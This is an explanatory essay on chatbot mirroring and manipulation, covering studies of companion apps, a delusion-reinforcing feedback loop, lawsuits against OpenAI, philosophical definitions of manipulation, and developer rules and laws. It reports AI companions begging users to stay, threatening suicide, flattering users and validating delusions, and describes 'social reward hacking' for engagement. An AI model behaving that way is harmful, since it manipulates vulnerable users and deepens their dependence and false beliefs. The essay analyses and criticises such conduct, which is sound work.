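Long-term users describe both mirroring and pressure. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Most also shared excerpts from their chats. The companions adapted closely to the user's perspective, made the relationship more intense and claimed to need care. Some begged for love or pressed unwanted sexual content on users, and one threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up.

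The excerpts are good evidence that companions wrote messages like these. Chen and Hiniker also claim that the systems are designed to hold on to users. A transcript cannot establish this, because a model might have learned the behaviour from romantic fiction. They recruited participants through online forums and from people who had posted publicly about their experiences, so the study cannot show how common the behaviour is.

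Frequently returning to a companion chatbot is not in itself a sign that something is wrong. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas points out that people also keep going back to a good friend, and that his earlier research found that chatbots made people feel less lonely.

### How many people use chatbots for company or advice

Estimates of how many people turn to chatbots for personal reasons vary widely. The Harvard Gazette cites a recent poll in which 27% of Americans said they used chatbots for purposes such as relationship advice, romantic chats or social connection. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) put the use of chatbots for companionship, emotional support and interpersonal advice at between 2% and 24%, and add that it seems to be increasing.

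Much of this range probably comes from what each survey counts. Asking a chatbot once how to word an apology to a sister counts as using it for relationship advice, but it has little in common with talking to an AI partner every night, and the difference matters for estimating risk. Dohnány and colleagues report that 700 million people use ChatGPT each week. If the percentages applied to all of them, between 14 million and 168 million people would be using it for company or personal advice. None of these figures measures how many people depend on a chatbot.

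### The belief-reinforcement loop

Dohnány and colleagues, several of them psychiatrists, offer the most detailed explanation of how agreement might harm someone over a longer period. They compare it to *folie à deux*, in which two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other.

Suppose a man suspects that his colleagues are plotting to get him fired. He tells a chatbot that two of them stopped talking when he walked in, and it replies that this does sound deliberate. He feels surer, so his next message treats the plot as a fact and mentions a meeting he wasn't invited to. The model bases its reply on the whole conversation, in which the plot is now an established premise, and explains the missing invitation as part of the plan. He counts this as a second piece of evidence and returns the next day with a third.

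The loop depends on both the chatbot and the man. The chatbot tends to validate users and build on whatever is already in the conversation. The man has confirmation bias, the common preference for information that supports what one already believes, and he also misjudges how much the chatbot's agreement counts as evidence. Suppose he starts out 20% sure of the plot (odds of 1 to 4) and thinks the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with him if the plot is real. Each agreeing reply then doubles his odds, so after three replies they are 2 to 1, and he is 67% sure. If the chatbot would have agreed with him either way, its replies were not evidence of a plot, and he should still be 20% sure.

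Dohnány and colleagues tested the idea with 300 simulated ten-turn conversations. One copy of GPT-4o mini played a worker with some degree of paranoia discussing a worrying event at the office. Another copy played the chatbot, with one of six characters, ranging from one that fed the paranoia to one that asked questions about it. The more paranoid either side was, the more paranoid the other became.

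This result is more convincing about the chatbot than about the user. Language models tend to continue in the same style and direction as the text they receive, so two copies of the same model would probably drift together on many subjects. A real person has other sources of information and may get bored, argue or stop to sleep. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users can reveal little about how people think.

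They expect some people to be at greater risk. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs from very little evidence. Lonely people may use chatbots more and have fewer friends who would tell them they are wrong. People with social anxiety may prefer a partner that cannot reject them, and so miss chances to test their beliefs against other people's. Anyone who dislikes a chatbot's answer can also ask again in a new conversation, which is harder to do with a relative or a doctor.

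It is less clear that the loop depends on rapport. Dohnány and colleagues think that an emotional bond makes people less sceptical, but say the direct evidence is limited. In one study they cite, people's beliefs about general knowledge shifted more if they considered the chatbot intelligent. Whether they considered it conscious mattered less. The man in the example might believe the chatbot because it seems well informed, even if he feels no warmth towards it.

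A chatbot could interrupt the loop by asking questions, such as whether the two colleagues might have been discussing something private. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) examined how GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika responded to vulnerable users. Over four weeks, GPT-4.1 asked fewer and fewer follow-up questions. In exploratory comparisons, it also asked fewer questions of people who reported more depression, anxiety and loneliness, though they may need such questions most. The audit describes the chatbots' replies and does not show that anyone's beliefs hardened as a result.

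### Reports from clinics and the press

Matthew Nour and Alastair Reid, two of the psychiatrists who wrote *Technological folie à deux*, report seeing similar dynamics in British mental health clinics, in people with emerging psychosis and mania. They do not say how many patients were involved or give details of individual cases, and they say it is difficult to infer causes from such reports. Nour also works for Microsoft AI, and two of their co-authors work for Google DeepMind.

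*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* cites a New York Times article about a man who talked to ChatGPT for 300 hours and became convinced that he had discovered a new mathematical formula and was a real-life superhero. A transcript of such a conversation can show who first suggested an idea and whether the chatbot ever questioned it, but not whether the user would have developed the delusion anyway.

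Cause and effect are especially hard to tell apart in mania and psychosis. Someone in the early stages of mania may sleep little, have grand ideas and talk for hours to anyone who will listen. A chatbot is always available, so long conversations with one may be a symptom of the illness, something that makes it worse, or both.

### Lawsuits

Most of what is public about these cases so far comes from one side, though courts may eventually examine some of them closely. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI at the start of December 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 complaints from two days in October, eight of them from state attorneys general. Florida had already sued in June.

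The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful. They also cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users, increase engagement and create dependency. That is an allegation about intent, whereas OpenAI describes what happened with the GPT-4o update as an accident, although it came partly from rewarding what users liked.

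Private plaintiffs describe several different ways in which a chatbot might cause harm, and only some of them involve mirroring:

- Some families say that ChatGPT validated a person's despair. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued in 2025 and published conversations in which they say it endorsed his "most harmful and self-destructive thoughts". According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, OpenAI denied responsibility and attributed any harm at least partly to his misuse of the product.
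- Others say that it deepened delusions. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports that Mariah Hill and Garrett Works blame months of psychological manipulation by ChatGPT for their psychosis. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a complaint in which a man with bipolar disorder had shared his delusions with the chatbot. A further suit concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in Connecticut in August 2025. Lawyers in that case argue that ChatGPT intensified his mental health crisis and failed to direct him to professional help.
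- The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026, say that it led their son somewhere new. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), he had asked about Stoicism, and they allege that over three months the chatbot steered him towards nihilism.

The first two kinds of allegation resemble the belief-reinforcement loop. The third is closer to persuasion, because the parents claim that the chatbot introduced the ideas instead of echoing them. The complete conversations could help settle which description fits each case, because they show who raised a subject first. Excerpts in a complaint are less useful because the plaintiffs' lawyers choose them.

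The Habib family says police investigators identified long philosophical conversations with AI as a contributing factor in their son's death. This is a second-hand account of what the police concluded, and even a police conclusion would not be a scientific test of cause.

The number of lawsuits is also a poor guide to the number of people harmed by mirroring. Some suits concern dangerous medical advice or the collection of children's data. In one, a man alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him, and prosecutors had dropped the criminal case against her for lack of evidence. Legal organisations that specialise in such cases can raise the count. Tech Justice Law, which filed the Habib, Hill and Works suits with other firms, had already brought a dozen others against OpenAI.

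### The missing rate of harm

Reported cases cannot show how common harm is, because they include only people who came to harm and attracted attention. ChatGPT has so many users that alarming cases would occur even if chatbots had no effect on mental health. Suppose that one person in 10,000 develops a first psychosis each year for unrelated reasons. Among 700 million users, that would be 70,000 people, many of whom would probably have talked to ChatGPT about their beliefs. If chatbots raised the risk by 1%, they would cause 700 more cases a year, which would be almost impossible to notice among the other 70,000.

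To detect such an effect, researchers would need to follow large numbers of users and similar non-users, and record who became ill and what their chatbots had written beforehand. Dohnány and colleagues don't estimate how often delusions follow chatbot use. The closest evidence they cite is from two studies by OpenAI and MIT, which found that heavy chatbot use was associated with more loneliness, social isolation and emotional dependence. A small group of the most isolated participants accounted for much of this, and people who are already lonely may use chatbots more. Other users report feeling happier, and some say they have fewer suicidal thoughts, so counting only harms would not show whether chatbots leave people worse off overall.

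## When rapport-building counts as manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and the answer determines whether a company can manipulate people by accident, as OpenAI may have done with its GPT-4o update. Under nearly all their accounts, a chatbot that repeats a user's word to make its answer easier to follow would not be manipulating the user. Philosophers disagree about whether a companion app manipulates an anxious person if it matches her mood because she then stays longer.

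Four invented cases help to show where the accounts differ:

- An assistant is helping a woman with her household budget. She calls her spreadsheet "the tracker", and the assistant calls it that too.
- A counselling bot reflects a client's statement. He writes, "I keep failing my kids", and it replies, "You feel you're letting your children down."
- A companion app matches an anxious user's mood. When she writes at midnight that something feels wrong, its reply sounds as worried as she does, because this lengthens sessions.
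- An automated sales agent copies a shopper's style. He types short, joking messages about headphones, and it jokes back before recommending an expensive pair.

### Hidden influence, bad reasons and pressure

The influential paper *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulating someone as intentionally and covertly influencing their decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them. Covertness distinguishes manipulation from persuasion, which offers people reasons to consider, and from coercion, which leaves them only one reasonable option, since both usually happen in the open.

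Their borderline example is a cafeteria that puts healthier food at eye level. They think this is plausibly manipulative, because it relies on a bias and works without people noticing, whereas a nutrition label is not. They add that the placement may still be justified, so calling an influence manipulative does not settle whether it is wrong overall.

Other accounts focus on how the influence affects a person's reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), by Robert Noggle, explains why it is not enough to say that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this definition covers little besides subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, but if it means any influence other than rational argument, it covers dressing smartly for a job interview. In Massimo Renzo's more careful version, manipulators exploit a person's ability to reason instead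 of bypassing it. They interfere with her efforts to respond to the reasons she has, so that she does the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason.

The trickery account similarly holds that a manipulator leads someone into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, misplaced attention or an emotion that doesn't fit the situation. In Shakespeare's play, Iago does all of this to Othello. But nagging and emotional blackmail need not trick anyone, so some philosophers also count pressure that falls short of coercion as manipulation. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any strict definition is possible and thinks that influences merely resemble clear cases of manipulation to varying degrees.

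Michael Klenk focuses instead on the influencer's attitude. On his view, people manipulate when they choose a method of influence without caring whether it shows the other person any reason to comply. A salesman who jokes with a customer only because it helps him sell would fit this description, even if everything he says about the product is true.

### Tests designed for AI

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, do not settle on one definition. They describe four marks of manipulation, each of which is hard to measure:

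- An incentive exists if changing the person would earn the system more reward in training.
- Intent, in a purely functional sense, means that the system acts as though it were planning for that effect and does so reliably, not by chance.
- Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her.
- Harm means that she would have been better off overall if the system had not acted as it did.

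To look for an incentive, a researcher can draw a diagram of causes and check whether any path runs from the system's action, through the person's state, to the system's reward. In the companion app, the path might be:

worried reply → user stays anxious → she keeps typing → longer session → more reward

But an incentive to influence users is little evidence of manipulation by itself. The assistant has one too if users rate clear answers higher, since saying "tracker" affects what the woman understands, which affects her rating. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a program that chooses the order of maths exercises, which has an incentive to change what students believe and would be useless without it.

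Harm is difficult to establish for a different reason. It depends on how the companion app's user would have been without the app, which nobody can observe. Suppose she is more anxious after six months. Other events in her life may have caused the change, so comparing her with her earlier self doesn't show whether the app harmed her. It is also unclear whether "without the app" means with a different app, with a friend or alone.

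*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), by El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, many of them at Google DeepMind, defines persuasion and manipulation in terms that developers could apply to a chatbot's messages. A message is persuasive if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change what someone believes, prefers or does. Rational persuasion does so with relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation does so by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making. Because persuasion includes reinforcing beliefs, a chatbot that mirrors a user's opinion can count as manipulative if it hardens that opinion in one of these ways, even if the opinion stays the same.

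These definitions do not mention intent or secrecy, and they separate harm in the process from harm in the outcome. If a chatbot gives someone honest reasons to eat more healthily and she develops an eating disorder, only the outcome is harmful. If it frightens her into a good diet by exaggerating the dangers of sugar, the process is harmful even though the outcome is good.

El-Sayed and colleagues list mirroring among six features that build trust and rapport, along with politeness, flattery and sycophancy. They rate the risk from this group as intermediate, lower than that of deception and higher than that of personalisation, though they say the ranking is not exact. They reason that rapport makes people more receptive to good arguments as well as to manipulation, but that a chatbot's warmth can suggest feelings it does not have. The evidence they cite on mirroring is that people enjoy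 an interaction more when a system mimics them, which does not show that they make worse decisions.

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that judging messages one at a time is not enough. People's wishes and opinions change during a long relationship with a chatbot, so a system cannot simply aim to satisfy wishes that it is helping to form. They call it "social reward hacking" when a system uses social cues to shape people's preferences or perceptions in ways that bring it short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, but harm their long-term wellbeing. The companion app closely fits this description.

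### Verdicts on the four cases

None of these researchers judged the four cases themselves. The table shows what their tests seem to imply.

| Test | Assistant | Counselling bot | Companion app | Sales agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | No | No | Yes, if someone intended it | Yes, if someone intended it and the shopper could not easily notice |
| Trickery | No | No, unless it feigns emotion | Yes, if her situation doesn't warrant the worry | Only if it misleads him |
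| Pressure | No | No | No, unless it pleads with her | No |
| Indifference to reasons (Klenk) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Four marks (Carroll and colleagues) | Incentive at most | Incentive at most | Possibly all four | Possibly all but harm, if the headphones suit him |
| Exploiting biases or misrepresenting information (El-Sayed and colleagues) | No | No, unless it feigns emotion | Yes | Only if liking the agent distorts his choice |

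The assistant is easy to clear of manipulation because echoing the woman's wording helps her understand the answer. El-Sayed and colleagues suggest that intelligibility is part of fair persuasion, since arguing with people in terms they cannot follow does not appeal to their reason. On that view, an assistant that kept to its own technical vocabulary could be less respectful than one that said "tracker".

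Whether the counselling bot manipulates its client depends on its exact words. If it says "You feel you're letting your children down", the client can check whether that is what he meant, and he can easily see what the bot is doing. "It breaks my heart to hear that" would claim an emotion, and if he believed the claim and relied on the bot's advice because of it, this would count as manipulation under the trickery account. The same applies if the bot restated a doubt as a fact by telling him that he had let his children down.

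Most of the tests that don't depend on intent count the companion app as manipulative. Its worried reply gives the user no information about whether anything is wrong, but may make her feel that something is. Krook (2025) worries in *Manipulation and the AI Act* that such loops could worsen someone's mental health over weeks, months or years through conversations that each seem insignificant. The pressure account misses this kind of case because the user faces no penalty for leaving, though it would classify as manipulative the companions in De Freitas and colleagues' audit that begged people not to go.

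The sales agent is the hardest case. Copying a shopper may well affect what he buys, as the electronics shop experiment suggests. But human sales staff also adapt to their customers, and a shopper expects a seller to try to be likeable. If the expensive headphones suit him best, he loses nothing by buying them. The agent could still be at fault on Renzo's account, because the shopper may have bought them for the wrong reason.

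All four cases involve mirroring words, style or mood. A chatbot that mirrors a user's views could also manipulate by giving only the facts that support them, as some chatbots did in the political experiments. El-Sayed and colleagues list this cherry-picking as one way to steer a choice. The facts can all be true. Carroll and colleagues point out that someone who wants to stop a friend from flying can tell her about recent plane crashes.

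### Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

The companion app might match its users' moods "because this lengthens sessions" in three senses. A designer might have asked for it after seeing that it kept people talking. Training that rewarded long sessions might have reinforced it without anyone asking for it. Or the app might be continuing the tone of the text it receives, as language models tend to do, with longer sessions as a side effect. The user would see the same messages in all three cases.

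If manipulation requires intention, as Susser and colleagues hold, only the designer's choice is a clear case. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, accepts that the standard accounts require a manipulative intention or attitude and notes that many algorithms that select online content involve neither. Graff concludes that manipulation is the wrong concept for much of such influence, and that we need a different way to explain why it is wrong.

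Requiring conscious intent may be too strict even for people. Marcia Baron argues that people can manipulate others by trying to get them to do something while being reckless about the method. Kate Manne describes a woman who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her, seemingly to make them feel guilty, though she has no conscious intention of doing so. If she can still be manipulating them, the lack of a conscious plan doesn't rule out manipulation by a chatbot or its developer.

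An account of manipulation that drops intention altogether can count too much as manipulation. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* describes Daniel, who suddenly wants to get drunk and relive the excitement of an old relationship because of how another person behaves. The influence bypasses his reasoning, but the other person has not manipulated him. The paper still defends an account without intention, provided that it can exclude cases like Daniel's.

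The obvious way to exclude mere errors is to ask whether the influence happens because of its effect. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) limits manipulation to influence that the system's objective rewards, but does not require intention. *Rethinking Manipulation*, which defends Klenk's approach, uses a similar test: whether an influence serves a function. For example, a website's design can function to keep people on the site even if no single person meant it to.

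Carroll and colleagues discuss testing for this by changing the consequences of a behaviour and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Suppose a developer retrained the companion app with users who left sooner whenever it sounded worried. If the app began to sound calm instead, its worried tone had probably developed because it kept people talking. If it still matched users' moods, the tone was probably ordinary echoing. The test is imperfect because retraining might not remove the old behaviour, but it does not require knowing the app's intent.

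Function is a better test than conscious intention because it separates an app that has learned to keep people using it from one that happens to mirror them. Applying this test doesn't mean blaming the software. Carroll and colleagues stress that designers remain responsible for making their systems safe, however unpredictable those systems become. In the third version of the app, the longer sessions begin as an accident, but a company that discovers the effect and keeps it for the extra revenue can no longer call it accidental.

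The same reasoning applies to the GPT-4o update. OpenAI said it did not plan the flattery, which bears on whether it intended to manipulate people. By Baron's standard, how much care the company took when it began rewarding the model for users' approval would also matter. Kirk and colleagues think social reward hacking may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it, because there is then no hostile party to watch for.

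### Whether an unnoticed echo is covert

People usually know when they are talking to a chatbot. In the experiment behind *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 98% of the 509 participants who saw no label still said afterwards that they had talked to an AI. But they did not know its purpose, and telling people that the chatbot was meant to persuade them made it less persuasive.

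A user might therefore be unaware that a chatbot echoes her, that the echo affects her, or that a company benefits from the effect. Carroll and colleagues doubt that the same kind of ignorance matters in every context. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) emphasizes purpose, defining AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective hidden from them.

Under the definition from Susser and colleagues, it also matters what the user could easily find out. The woman with the spreadsheet can scroll up and see that she used the word "tracker" first. The shopper could notice the jokes if he thought about them, but he is unlikely to notice that the agent uses pronouns at the same rate as he does. Neither can tell from the conversation what the system's training rewarded. *AI and My Values* (2026) argues that this makes chatbots different from people, whose ulterior motives others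 can sometimes sense. A chatbot could mirror a user's values perfectly and still act against the user's interests.

Susser and colleagues count influence as manipulation only if it is hidden, intentional and exploits a weakness. Friends who match each other's function words without noticing don't meet this definition, because they converge through priming and are neither trying to influence each other nor exploiting a weakness. A sales agent might meet it if a company has instructed the agent to copy shoppers because they buy more from someone like themselves.

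A stronger objection from the opposite direction is that some manipulation is visible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone. The parent knows what is happening and why. Susser and colleagues reply that someone who openly guilts or tempts another person is usually trying to hide the strategy and failing. This is hard to believe of the teenager, or of a companion app that sends messages begging its user not to leave. Carroll and colleagues would classify influence that someone notices but does not accept as coercion, which also seems too strong a word for a plea the user can ignore. Secrecy is therefore better seen as an aid to manipulation than as a condition for it.

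Revealing the purpose of the rapport-building would help the shopper more than the anxious user. He could discount the agent's charm once he knew it was a sales technique, but she might know that her companion matches her mood to keep her talking and still feel more anxious after reading its reply. Krook argues that this kind of harm can occur even when people know they are using an AI, and cites evidence that AI labels may deepen their trust.

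Researchers also can't establish covertness just by asking people what they noticed. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 29.5% of those who saw no AI label remembered seeing one. Carroll and colleagues say that asking people whether a system influenced them can encourage them to say yes. It might be safer to show users several transcripts, only some of which contain mirroring, and see whether they can identify the ones that do.

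### Whether it matters that the user enjoys it

Many people want a chatbot that sounds like them. Carroll and colleagues hold that if someone knows about an influence and meaningfully agrees to it, the influence is persuasion rather than manipulation. People pay for fitness coaching and weight-loss programs partly because they want someone to push them. A user who turns on a tone-matching setting, knowing what it does, has little reason to object when the chatbot mirrors her.

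Enjoyment is weaker than agreement, though, because a person can enjoy an influence she doesn't know about. She can also agree to one thing and get another. The companion app's user may have wanted sympathy without wanting the app to keep her worried so that she stays online.

Sarah Buss argues that even unannounced manipulation is often harmless or valuable. Courtship involves a good deal of it, and she doubts that an autonomous person would rationally want to be free of it. Cohen makes a similar point about small efforts to ease awkwardness between people. If they are right, a chatbot that relaxes a shy user by adopting her way of talking may be doing nothing wrong.

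One reply draws on Patricia Greenspan's view that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship. Those terms vary. Flirting is part of courtship, and a shopper expects some salesmanship. An app that presents itself as a friend invites its user to expect a friend's concern, so using her anxiety to sell her more subscription time would break the terms the company itself had suggested. The sales agent could also break its terms if the shop advertised it as an impartial adviser.

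A more fundamental difficulty is that the influence itself may make users want it. Kirk and colleagues describe a blogger's account of unexpectedly falling in love with a chatbot. He talked to it for hours and enjoyed its company more than that of almost anyone else. Afterwards he called the experience an emotional hijacking, and his enjoyment was part of what he came to object to.

Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance how they want a system to affect them, for example how much time they would like to spend on it next month, and perhaps asking afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. Suppose a user says in January that she wants to spend 20 minutes an evening with her companion, but by June she spends two hours and says she is happy with that. The January answer counts against the app, though people are entitled to change their minds. Her approval in June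 counts in its favour, but the app has been influencing her for five months, so her approval would mean more if she still gave it after a few weeks without the app.

Some philosophers would object that the app undermines her autonomy, her ability to make choices that are really her own. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a fully autonomous person can still be manipulated, so anyone who claims that a technology reduces autonomy needs evidence. That demand is fair and applies to chatbots too, since the user might choose her two hours with a clear head.

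Good effects do not remove every objection either. A crisis bot might first match a frightened man's tone and then gradually become calmer, so that he calms down without noticing why. Many philosophers would say there is some reason to avoid such covert steering, but that his safety can outweigh it. They would still prefer an equally effective method that he knew about, such as the bot suggesting he slow down with it. The companion app lacks this defence because it steers its user away from calm and mainly benefits the company.

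## Rules and design measures against manipulative rapport

Developers and legislators have written many rules about flattery, emotional dependence and manipulation, but few deal with mirroring itself. OpenAI comes closest, because it wants its models to adapt their style to each user without guessing which opinions the user would like to hear. The laws mostly cover harm, disclosure and help for people in crisis. There is little evidence for the usual remedies. In one trial, a 15-minute lesson on how language models work made people harder to persuade, but it probably made them more resistant to honest persuasion too.

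### What developers' rules say

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* reported that in early 2025 OpenAI wanted them to be "a firm sounding board" instead of "a sponge that doles out praise". That April, OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that flattered users, so a published rule does not guarantee how a model will behave.

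OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and dropped most of its detailed instructions about style (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI now wants style to follow each user's preferences, as indicated by their feedback and context. It is stricter about opinions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear.

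This is nearly a rule about mirroring, and it treats style and views differently. OpenAI wants the model to copy the office worker's "tmrw", but the model breaks the rule if it tells her to resign because her mood suggests she would like to hear that.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an OpenAI example in which a user who once mentioned being "a committed Democrat" asks about a Supreme Court decision on the powers of government agencies. The good answer gives the arguments of supporters and critics, while the bad one complains about the court's "conservative majority". According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, OpenAI wants users never to have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation.

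That example is easy, and thezvi complains that many of the new ones are. A harder case would be the office worker who asks for career advice after weeks of complaining about her job. Her complaints are relevant but one-sided. Another of OpenAI's examples, described by Infobae, offers some help. When a user compares job offers, the model may use priorities the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it shows these assumptions and lets the user correct them.

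In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models not to form relationships that weaken a user's ability or wish to have relationships with people. In one example, a user admits to developing romantic feelings for the chatbot, which replies that it feels a special connection too and sees the user as others never could. OpenAI labels this reply "Mirrors user's emotion and suggests an exclusive connection". It is unclear whether OpenAI would accept the mirrored emotion without the suggestion of exclusivity.

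The same version allowed a chatbot to repeat a user's words without adopting his beliefs. When a user says that newscasters can read his thoughts, OpenAI recommends that the chatbot acknowledge that he has noticed a strong link between his thoughts and the news, then ask whether the link ever failed. OpenAI considers this reply inadequate if the user is also distressed, because it ignores his distress.

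Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets a more general standard. Claude should not flatter people or try to make them rely on it in ways that don't serve them. It should influence beliefs through legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument, without exploiting psychological weaknesses. Anthropic adds that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. Claude would have no trouble disclosing that it calls a spreadsheet "the tracker" because the user does, but it would be uncomfortable disclosing that it sounded worried to keep an anxious user online. The constitution lets Claude adapt its tone to the setting as long as its underlying values stay the same.

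Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, has put more emphasis on limiting access. In October 2025, it announced that it would stop letting people under 18 have open-ended conversations with its characters. This may protect teenagers, but it doesn't address how the characters win adults' affection.

All of these rules describe what a company wants from its models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Model Spec.

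### The European ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if three conditions are met. The technique must aim to distort a person's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and this must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or someone else. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

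The European Commission's guidelines, which do not bind courts, explain the Act's vaguer terms. Broadly, a technique is manipulative if its design or objective aim is to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. Whether harm is significant depends on factors such as how severe, lasting and reversible it is, and how vulnerable the affected people are. The Act's recitals add that a company need not intend the harm, and that harm can build up over time.

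Suppose a lonely man talks to a companion app every evening. When he sounds low, the app sounds low too, because the company has found that this keeps people talking. Over six months, his sessions grow from half an hour to three hours, he stops visiting his sister, and he becomes depressed.

The app is clearly an AI system in use, so the first open question is about its technique. Matching his mood isn't subliminal, because he can read every word, and it may not be deceptive unless the app claims to feel low. It could well be purposefully manipulative, because the company chose it to keep him on the app longer. If the model had merely continued the tone of his messages, purpose would be much harder to establish, at least until the company discovered the effect and decided to keep it.

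The matching must also have impaired his ability to make an informed decision. Longer sessions alone do not prove this, because people also spend longer on an app they enjoy. Stronger evidence would be that he repeatedly tried to stop and the app's gloomy replies drew him back, or that he took its gloom as a sign that his situation was hopeless.

A regulator would also need to point to a decision that a user would not otherwise have made, such as staying up until two or cancelling a visit. The company's tests might help. If it had turned on mood matching for a random half of its users, and they talked 40 minutes longer each night than the other half, the matching must have caused the average difference. But the regulator still would not know whether this particular user was one of the people affected.

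The last requirement is significant harm. One late night would not be enough, but six months of isolation and depression might be. Lonely people also become depressed without companion apps, so it would be hard to prove that this app caused his depression. But the Act covers harm that is reasonably likely, so a regulator could rely on evidence about similar users.

The ban therefore probably covers the app if company records show that the company chose mood matching to prolong use and knew that isolated users were getting worse. Without such records, a regulator would struggle to prove almost every requirement. In the audit of companion apps described earlier, for example, some replies to a goodbye were plainly manipulative, but on average they kept people for less than two extra minutes.

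Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The European Commission's guidelines say that loneliness does not count as such a situation because anyone can experience it, though exploiting it may still fall under the Act's separate ban on manipulation. A lonely 14-year-old would have a stronger case under Article 5(1)(b) than a lonely adult because the article covers vulnerabilities due to age.

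### Companion chatbots in American and Chinese rules

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's, known as SB 243, in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

New York and California have different rules on reminders. In New York, a companion chatbot must tell every user that they are not talking to a human at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours if it continues. California requires a notice only if a reasonable person might think the chatbot was human. It requires reminders every three hours only for users the company knows are minors, and these must also suggest taking a break.

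Neither law bans mirroring. New York's law defines an AI companion partly by whether it remembers earlier conversations and asks unprompted questions about emotions, but it does not restrict either behavior. An early draft of the Californian bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps against rewarding users at unpredictable intervals to keep them engaged, but legislators removed the requirement. Under both laws as enacted, the lonely man's app could keep matching his mood if it sent the required notices and had a procedure for responding to suicidal users.

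The draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 cover services that imitate human personality and communication to interact with people emotionally. Providers could not make it a design goal to replace users' social contact, control them psychologically or make them dependent. They would also have to remind people to pause after two hours of continuous use and make it easy to leave. The draft would apply to the mood-matching app more directly than the European ban does, because it would prohibit the company's goal of making users dependent even without proof of significant harm.

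The draft would require providers to assess users' emotions and dependence, but a company that can detect users' loneliness in order to help them could also use that information to sell them things. Close monitoring would also reduce users' privacy in conversations they may consider intimate.

### Labels and reminders

Labels identifying chatbots as AI are cheap to add and popular with legislators. The EU's AI Act also requires providers to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. But most chatbot users learn nothing new from a label, since nearly everyone in the transparency experiment described earlier knew without one that they had talked to an AI.

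*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which disclosing that a text came from an AI reduced people's trust, but according to *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), such labels do not reliably reduce a message's influence. These findings are compatible because people can trust a source less and still find its argument convincing. Labels that reveal a persuasive purpose look more promising, since they weakened the chatbot's influence in the transparency experiment.

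Marusich and colleagues also describe a comparison of several ways to help people rely on AI sensibly. Disclaimers that stayed on the screen tended to help. Some other measures reduced excessive reliance but slowed people's decisions. The research used logic questions from a law school admission test, which have correct answers and little emotional content, so it is weak evidence about attachment to a companion chatbot.

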